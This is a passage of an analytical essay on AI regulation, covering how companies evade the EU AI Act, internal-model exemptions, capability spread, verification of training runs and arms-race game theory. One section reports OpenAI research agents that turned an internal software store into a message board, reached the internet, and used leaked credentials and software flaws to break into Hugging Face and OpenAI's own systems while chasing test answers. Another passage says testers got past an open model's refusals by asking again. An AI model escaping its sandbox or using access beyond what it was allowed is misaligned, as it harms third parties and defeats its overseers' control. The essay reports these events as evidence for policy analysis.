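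The other explanation is commercial. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match it. SB 53 fits this explanation fairly well, since Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing safety frameworks before California required them to, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. An expert at a think tank doubted in 2024 that developers were using regulation to keep out rivals, because developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth close to $1 trillion and have much more to protect.

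A company can have both motives, so the terms it accepts are more useful evidence. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that developers of powerful models should need a licence, and 15 months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which did not require one. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI really wanted federal rules instead of state ones. But a company that supports regulation only where it is unlikely to pass gives up very little. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

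Voluntary promises are easier for companies to accept. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

State legislatures have passed binding laws despite industry opposition and a presidential order against state AI rules. Some of these laws lost their strictest provisions before they took their final form. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's weaker law. Illinois, however, passed a law in 2026 that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, a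 requirement also in the California bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

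## How companies can avoid a country's AI law

A company that fails to block a law can still try jurisdictional evasion, which means avoiding the law by changing where it builds or keeps a model, or who may buy it. Much of this is legal, and a company that stops selling in a country may have decided that the market is not worth the trouble. How well evasion works depends on what makes the law apply to the company.

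### What ties a law to a company

A country's law may apply to a company because the company is based there, does the regulated work there, or sells there. A developer can avoid a French rule on training by training in Norway, but it can avoid a French rule on sales only by giving up its French customers.

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a company depends mainly on where it sells its products. A developer anywhere in the world has duties once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains to companies in Turkey. The Act reaches further for AI systems, which are products built around a model. It also applies to companies in the EU that use a system, and to foreign companies if the system's output is used in the EU, according to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). The Act could therefore apply to a Texas firm that ranks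 job applicants for its Berlin office using an AI system it runs only in Texas.

Legislators can write a law to cover AI models with any of several ties to their territory. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered frontier models that companies developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state.

### The ways out

The most drastic way for a company to avoid a country's AI law is to move abroad, but this is nearly useless against the EU's AI Act. The Act applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are based outside the EU, because they have European customers. Moving works better against a law that applies only to local companies.

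Training a model abroad has protected a developer from a legal claim at least once. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for using its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that any of the training had happened in Britain. EU legislators tried to prevent this in the preamble to the AI Act, which extends the duty to have a policy on EU copyright to any developer that sells in Europe, wherever it trained the model. However, a preamble is not binding in itself.

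A company can also withhold a product from a region. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries, but not in the EU, where it launched two months later, after the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones for about five months after their American launch, citing EU competition rules. Meta's 2024 licence for some of its Llama models that handle images gave no rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models.

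These cases mostly arose from privacy and competition law, so they provide little evidence about the AI Act itself. Google and Apple launched in Europe within months, which suggests they wanted time or a better bargaining position more than they wanted to leave.

A company can use a model internally without selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo. A developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it to write software or help train the next model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes AI research as one of the most consequential and worrying of these uses. Keeping models internal becomes more attractive as they do more of their developers' research.

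A company trying to avoid EU law could release a model only to selected partners. Anthropic released Mythos this way, though probably not to avoid EU law. European authorities could not test the model themselves, but UK AISI could, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. A spokesman then said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

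A company that refuses to sign a voluntary code avoids the code's commitments but not the law. When Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act for any of its models on the EU market.

Signing a code does not guarantee compliance either. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summaries of training data that the Act requires, although OpenAI and Google had signed the whole code. Cost is a poor excuse, because small open-source teams had managed it. Four of the five published summaries that the paper reviewed passed. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but all three companies had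 since released newer ones. They were failing to meet a duty, rather than using a loophole, at a time when nobody could yet fine them.

### Comply, sell a separate version or leave

Suppose that a developer makes a yearly profit $P$ in the EU before the cost of following its AI rules, and that following them there costs $C$. It could sell one version everywhere that meets the EU's rules, which would cost it $D$ in lost profit outside Europe. Or it could make a separate European version at an extra cost of $S$. Its profit from each choice, compared with leaving, is

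$$P - C - D \quad \text{or} \quad P - C - S.$$

The company stays if $P$ is greater than $C$ plus the smaller of $D$ and $S$. If it stays, it follows the EU's rules worldwide when $D < S$.

In the table, $C$ is €200 million and $S$ is €300 million.

| | One version worldwide | Separate European version | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the EU is €2 billion; following its rules elsewhere costs €100 million | **€1.7 billion** | €1.5 billion | 0 |
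| Profit in the EU is €2 billion; following its rules elsewhere costs €800 million | €1 billion | **€1.5 billion** | 0 |
| Profit in the EU is €400 million; following its rules elsewhere costs €800 million | −€600 million | −€100 million | **0** |

An example of the top row might be a security test that the company would mostly run anyway. In the middle row, the EU might require two extra months of testing before a release. The company would lose sales to rivals if it waited everywhere, so it launches on time in America and two months later in Europe. In the bottom row, the European market is too small to justify either version.

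Real companies can also leave for a while and return when compliance is cheaper, or stay without complying and hope not to be caught. Leaving can cost a company more than the profit it loses while away, because customers who switch to a rival may not come back.

None of this restrains a developer that keeps its model internal, because it has no European sales of that model to lose.

### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

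When $D$ is smaller than $S$, the EU in effect writes a rule for customers in other countries too. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that it depends on five conditions: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict rules, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

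The EU has a market of about 450 million people, and its rules for frontier models are among the strictest in the world, but it is doubtful that the AI Office can enforce them with so few staff. Companies can't easily avoid rules on sales to European consumers by moving abroad, because few of those consumers will leave the EU to get better AI. This applies only to models that companies sell to them, and the most capable model at any time may be one that its developer has not released.

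Whether a company can offer a different version of its product in one country to comply with a rule there depends on what the rule covers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer is likely to train a separate one just for Europe. Rules on how companies train their models, protect them from theft or test them for dangerous abilities therefore tend to have worldwide effects. But companies can easily vary features and launch dates by country. Switching off image generation for users in France, or showing a warning only to them, costs very little.

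When the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American company, which put them out of the law's reach.

The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be strongest for safety testing and security, which matter most at the frontier, and weaker for consumer protection. It will also be hard to measure, because several developers published safety frameworks before the EU required anything similar, and the EU may have had little influence on those frameworks.

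### The break-in at Hugging Face

The weakness of a law tied to sales became obvious in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI had never planned to sell did most of the damage.

The trouble began during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of them. But the agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Agents came to use the store as a message board, and on 26 May one found a way to reach the internet through it.

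An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand its significance. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

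They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next two days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. They reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours.

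Many of the agents already had the hidden codes. They kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Meanwhile, the agents had attacked OpenAI's own network, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause, and the company announced its role two days later.

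Most of the activity came from an internal research model. OpenAI (2026) called it a prototype that was "never intended for public release" and deactivated it after the incident. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset.

### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties for the most capable models covered OpenAI's internal model.

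The EU AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally, because its duties apply to models placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a separate article exempts testing before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) treats these provisions together as a structural gap that arose because the legislators had finished products in mind.

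Pistillo sets out how the EU's AI Act could still cover a model used only inside a company. To do useful work there, a model usually needs tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. A company that supplies such a system for its own use in the EU puts it into service. Under the Act's preamble, the model inside that system then counts as placed on the market. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin used an unreleased model to write software, the Act might therefore have covered that model even though nobody outside the company could buy it.

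Pistillo also points out that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover weaker specialised systems that a company uses internally but not its internal general-purpose models, which are usually more capable and more dangerous. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house.

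This argument has limits. The same preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, although Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. Most importantly, Pistillo accepts that testing before a company puts a model into use is probably exempt. OpenAI was still testing its model when the agents broke out, so the Act might not apply even under this broad reading.

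The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act uses that term for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial, even though Hugging Face's real servers were involved.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different answer from a Commission official. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This would let officials act after a break-in but do less to prevent one, because a developer would not have to secure the model under the Act until it had escaped.

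GPT-5.6 Sol may give the Commission a stronger case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts a model's life from its main training run, and the duties apply throughout that life. For a model that a company sells, they therefore also cover testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. The obvious example would be an attack by an unreleased model acting alone.

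Some American states deal with internal models more directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally. Illinois's law covers development as well as release. Huxiu notes, however, that the main disclosure duties in both states still begin when a company releases a model.

### The Commission's inquiries

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later. By September, OpenAI had also sent it a report about agents that hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). That case has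 a clearer link to the EU than a break-in at an American company.

The Commission then asked both developers how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission sent each developer two requests and had their replies by 24 November.

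In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. People familiar with the plan said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were reading the replies.

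If the Commission opens a case, a court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes. OpenAI could also argue about timing, because the duties had applied since August 2025 but the power to fine a company for breaking them began only after the attack. Until a court rules, a cautious company has some reason to treat its internal models as covered, because it could face a large fine if it guesses wrong.

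American authorities do not depend on this exemption. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, 15 states have told it to keep its documents, and California has sued the company.

### Could a frontier developer simply move?

Koonin thinks regulators who want to supervise AI developers the way banks are supervised have overlooked how much more easily an AI developer can escape its supervisor. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it is "jurisdictionally captive" and its supervisor has leverage over it. An AI laboratory that found its supervisor intolerable could relocate, spread its work across several countries or publish its models.

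Banks have some freedom to move their headquarters between countries. HSBC moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to London in 1993, and spent much of 2015 considering whether to leave London before deciding to stay. But a bank that wants to take deposits in a country needs that country's permission, wherever its headquarters are, and most AI developers need no comparable licence.

However, they have other ties. Frontier training depends on huge data centres, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion to build, by industry estimates. Companies need electricity to run it and thousands of advanced chips, which the US government can stop them from taking to another country. Much of the money comes from American investors. Many of the researchers live around San Francisco, and some might not want to move to a country their employer chose for its weak AI law.

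A company would gain little by moving only its legal headquarters abroad and running its existing data centres from there. The country with the data centres could still regulate what happens in them, and under US tax law a company that reincorporates abroad with essentially the same shareholders usually still counts as American. The US government can also apply export controls to models, as it did to Anthropic's in June 2026.

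So far, frontier developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans, and that October it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

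Smaller companies do move. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, apparently more to reach foreign investors and customers than to escape AI rules. It built its product on other companies' models, so it had no frontier training operation to move. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, the Chinese government opened a review of the sale despite the company's move.

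Economists have studied the same worry about environmental rules for decades. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, factories will move to countries where they may pollute more. In 1995 Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the evidence for American manufacturing and found little sign that environmental rules had much harmed its competitiveness. Ten years later Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier suggested two reasons. Controlling pollution was a small part of most industries' total costs, and the industries with the highest pollution costs were also the hardest to move.

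Later studies did find effects. Levinson and Scott Taylor showed in 2008 that US net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that stricter American air pollution rules led the multinational companies they covered to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. Companies like these could respond by making their next investment abroad, without having to move an existing American factory.

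AI developers resemble industries that are hard to move, because their data centres are expensive and safety rules probably cost them little compared with computing power. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours. Still, a government with strict rules should probably worry less about losing a whole company than about losing its next data centre or research office.

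Most of these ties keep developers in the United States, where Congress has passed no binding law for frontier models. The EU has passed one, but its main leverage over the same companies is their desire to sell to Europeans.

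## Research spread across countries and hard to verify

A binding law from Congress on frontier models would cover nearly every company at the frontier, but not researchers in other countries who can build something similar a few months later. Koonin argues that no national supervisor has jurisdiction over the thousands of groups worldwide that develop AI with published methods and computing power that anyone can buy. Even if every company in a country obeyed a rule, the capability it was meant to control could still reach that country from outside.

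### How a capability spreads

Much of the knowledge needed to build frontier AI is public. Researchers have published the basic network design behind modern language models, the technique of training on people's ratings of answers, and the scaling laws that predict how much a model improves with more computation. Even when a developer keeps its method secret, rivals can see from the results that something works. After OpenAI released o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training computation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the older example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months.

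Copying is still slow and expensive. A follower has to work out which ideas matter and then do its own training, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to do their own research even when they can draw on other people's discoveries.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, such as from OpenAI to Mistral in France. So far, pay has mostly drawn them to the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek in China. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, with most of the fall coming recently. If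 that continues, more of the world's AI experts will work outside the reach of American law.

A developer can also learn from a rival's finished model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's essay suggests that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, when about 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability. Smaller copies perform worse. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 28.9%. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

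Developers can block suspicious accounts or keep their best models private, but the law helps them less. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's parameters, so developers accuse the copiers of breaking their terms of service instead.

Open-weight models spread capability fastest, because nobody has to rebuild them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK testing institute AISI, explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often train away the model's refusals. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

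The same freedom also has uses. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked closed models for help with its defence, but their safeguards made them refuse, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, as @IT also reports, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave most of them available. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

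A developer that cannot buy enough chips can rent them from a cloud company, possibly in another country. Epoch AI's essay lists this, along with smuggling, as a way for Chinese developers to get around American export controls. The cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they are renting, but it may not know what the customer is computing.

### How many months the followers need

The figures below measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, UK AISI, and a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The last row gives the engineer Sebastian Raschka's results, which appear in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

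| What the comparison measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills, models released up to June 2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability on the day of release, May 2024 to December 2026 (Raschka) | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

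The true lag may be longer than four months, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis that also used private tests, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the lag might be closer to eight months.

A lag measured in months can also hide a recent jump at the frontier. UK AISI compared open models with closed ones from before Mythos, and warned that its comparison did not predict when open models would catch up with Mythos. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting one closed model could no longer contain its abilities, because freely available models had caught up. That was premature, since the following month *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model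 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on hacking tests.

But an attacker doesn't always need the best model. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on a general index. Someone with one good graphics card therefore waits longer for frontier performance, though Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on such hardware could match it within a year.

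The lag between countries is somewhat larger. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging 7. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the gap as effectively closed, because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The two findings are compatible, since a small difference in score can take months to make up.

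AI research has spread across countries much more than computing power has. According to the United Nations University, China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. In 2025, China produced 30 notable models and the United States produced 50. But MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the US share of computing power for frontier AI at about 75%, China's at 15%, the EU's at less than 5% and everyone else's at about 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures by electrical power, puts China's share at around 11%.

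### What a $100 million capability costs two years later

Falling prices put a capability within reach of more people even if nobody steals or copies anything. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

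Suppose that a government pays $100 million in usage charges to have AI agents search all its software for security flaws. If the cost keeps falling 13-fold a year, the same search two years later would cost

$$\frac{\$100\ \text{million}}{13^2} \approx \$0.6\ \text{million}.$$

A criminal group could afford that. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would leave the price between $1 million and $4 million. Roodman and Bye found that the fall in costs also slows over time, from about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

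These figures cover the cost of using a model, and training costs need not fall at the same rate. Part of the drop in usage prices comes from competition, since the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until rivals offer it too. Another part probably comes from developers distilling large models into small ones. The small models are cheap to run, but developers can only make them after someone has paid to train a large one.

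Training the same model in the same way gets cheaper mainly because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year. From this alone, a $100 million training run would cost $45 million two years later. If better methods also cut the computation needed to a third each year, the rate used earlier to illustrate compute thresholds, it would cost about $5 million. How fast methods improve is very uncertain, and *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the rate is far higher for developers who are catching up.

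The 13-fold estimate therefore matters most for models that people can already download or steal, because they then pay to run the model but not to train it.

### Koonin's case that nobody could check

If capability crosses borders this easily, governments might want to limit development together, but each would need to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. Koonin thinks they could not know, and compares AI with two older dangers.

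A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enrichment plants or reactors, and it usually tests its weapons. Satellites, seismometers and air samples can reveal these facilities and tests. The country also needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can weigh and count. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all deceived the agency for a time, but inspectors at least had places to visit and materials to measure.

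Biological weapons leave fewer traces. A good laboratory may be enough to make one, but the makers might have to order DNA from a company that screens for dangerous sequences. They may also need large trials on animals or people, and a country planning to release a disease might vaccinate its own population first. Koonin warns that AI is weakening even these checks, because it could help someone design a sequence that screening would miss.

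Koonin sees no equivalent trace for AI. Data centres serve many purposes, the chips are on sale, and a model is a file that someone can copy in seconds and run unseen. From outside, a developer training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same as a meteorologist forecasting the weather. Koonin concludes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", and that domestic rules can hold domestic companies accountable but cannot restrain AI development worldwide.

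### Watching a data centre from space

A large training run is harder to hide than that suggests. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Chinese AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, mostly from satellite images. Epoch's analysts dated the clearing of the land to October 2023 and followed the construction of each building. Only two of the site's three zones have the heavy cooling equipment typical of AI work. The analysts judged that a building was running when they saw water vapour above the cooling towers or coloured smears over the fans. The smears appear because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, while the fan blades are moving. In one case cars had also appeared outside.

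From the cooling equipment and other evidence, they estimate that the site draws 170 megawatts and has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Neither could be hidden in a home, and hiding either in a bunker would be difficult.

Governments could also count chips at the source. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia's designs supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to UNU, and five American companies owned 71% of that power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's main alternative, Huawei, is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

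Control through Western suppliers may weaken, though. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

Chip records, power use and inspections would each tell governments something different.

- Chip records show roughly how much computing power each company has bought. The public counts rest on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips. It also does not show which country an owner keeps its chips in.
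- Power use and cooling show that a large site exists, when it starts running and about how big it is. They do not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
- Inspectors on site could count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and see whether fast cables join thousands of them together, as a big training run requires. To learn what a run produced, they would need the operator's logs and code, which a company would guard as trade secrets and a government perhaps as military ones.

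In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to narrow that last gap. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors could later use the snapshots to check the developer's account of the training run. Inspectors would learn nothing about chips outside the scheme. It would also need the agreement of governments, and rivals might refuse.

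### Runs too small to notice

How visible a training run is depends mostly on its size. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. A run of $C$ operations that lasts 100 days, or $8.64 \times 10^6$ seconds, therefore needs about

$$N = \frac{C}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}}$$

chips. The table applies this to three models, using training estimates from Epoch AI, which describes the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The last column is the model's score on its index of general capability.

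| Model | Released | Operations in training | H100 chips for 100 days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 145,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 19,000 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 1,700 | 148 |

Grok 4 would have needed nearly twice the capacity of the whole Horinger site. Half a year later, Moonshot reached about the same score with roughly a ninetieth of the computation, which is below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison exaggerates the usual difference. But 1,700 chips would take up only about 2% of Horinger, and a satellite could not distinguish their work from other work in a large data centre.

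At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for 100 days would cost about $8 million, not counting failed experiments. That is well over an ordinary credit card limit, but many companies and almost any government could pay it. The cloud company would at least notice such a large customer. Koonin's argument therefore fits Kimi K2.5 much better than it fits Grok 4.

### What a few governments could oversee

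A small group of governments could keep track of the largest training runs if they were willing. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power, and Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's data that they account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models. With Taiwan's help, they could compare chip sales with the data centers they see in satellite images and send inspectors where the numbers did not match. They would probably miss some smuggled chips, but hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be hard, and scattering them would slow training because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

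The same governments could do little about a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, except by making cloud companies report large customers. They would have even less control over models that developers have already published, because nobody could find every copy and removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than training it. A government can still punish people who use a copy to commit crimes, or order companies in its own country to stop offering the model.

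Oversight of the largest runs would therefore mostly give officials time to act. At the lags measured in 2026, officials who found a dangerous ability in a new closed model would have perhaps four to seven months before an open-weight model had it too, or longer if the public tests understate the gap. UK AISI describes this period as a window for defenders to prepare, for example by using the closed model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

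A limit on the largest training runs might also slow the followers, because they get much of their progress from the leaders' ideas and outputs. According to Epoch AI's essay, copying and distillation mainly help a developer catch up. To overtake the leaders, it would need new ideas of its own or more computing power, and of the two, a big increase in computing power is the one other governments could see.

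## Why rival states may regulate too little

The United States and China could together track most large training runs, but only if both governments wanted to. Each may hesitate, even if it would like the whole world to be more careful, because a rule that slows its own developers could let the other country pull ahead. Rival states therefore have an incentive to regulate AI less than they would if each were sure the other would hold back too. This arms-race problem applies to rules that slow frontier development, but not to rules such as a ban on fake nude images, which would not reduce a country's lead.

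### Two versions of the same race

Suppose two equally matched states are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each must either regulate its developers strictly or race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe this choice with four quantities. The state that builds AGI first gains $A$. The other gains $B$, because it can still adopt the technology later. If only one state regulates, its chance of finishing first is $x$, which is less than one half. If either state races, both lose $c$ from the added risk of catastrophe.

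Let $A = 10$, $B = 2$, $x = 0.25$ and $c = 1$. If both states regulate, each has an even chance of getting 10 or 2, for an average of 6. If only one races, it gets $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 - 1 = 7$ on average, and the other gets 3. If both race, each gets $6 - 1 = 5$. The table lists a state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| Catastrophe costs 1 | Rival regulates | Rival races |
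|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Race | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other regulates, racing yields 7 instead of 6, and if the other races, it yields 5 instead of 3. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to regulate would not help by itself, because each state would gain by breaking it.

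Now raise the cost of catastrophe from 1 to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Catastrophe costs 3 | Rival regulates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Race | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

In some cases, a state does better by regulating if it expects its rival to regulate, but by racing if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both states would prefer that both regulate, but they may still race because neither trusts the other.

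Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

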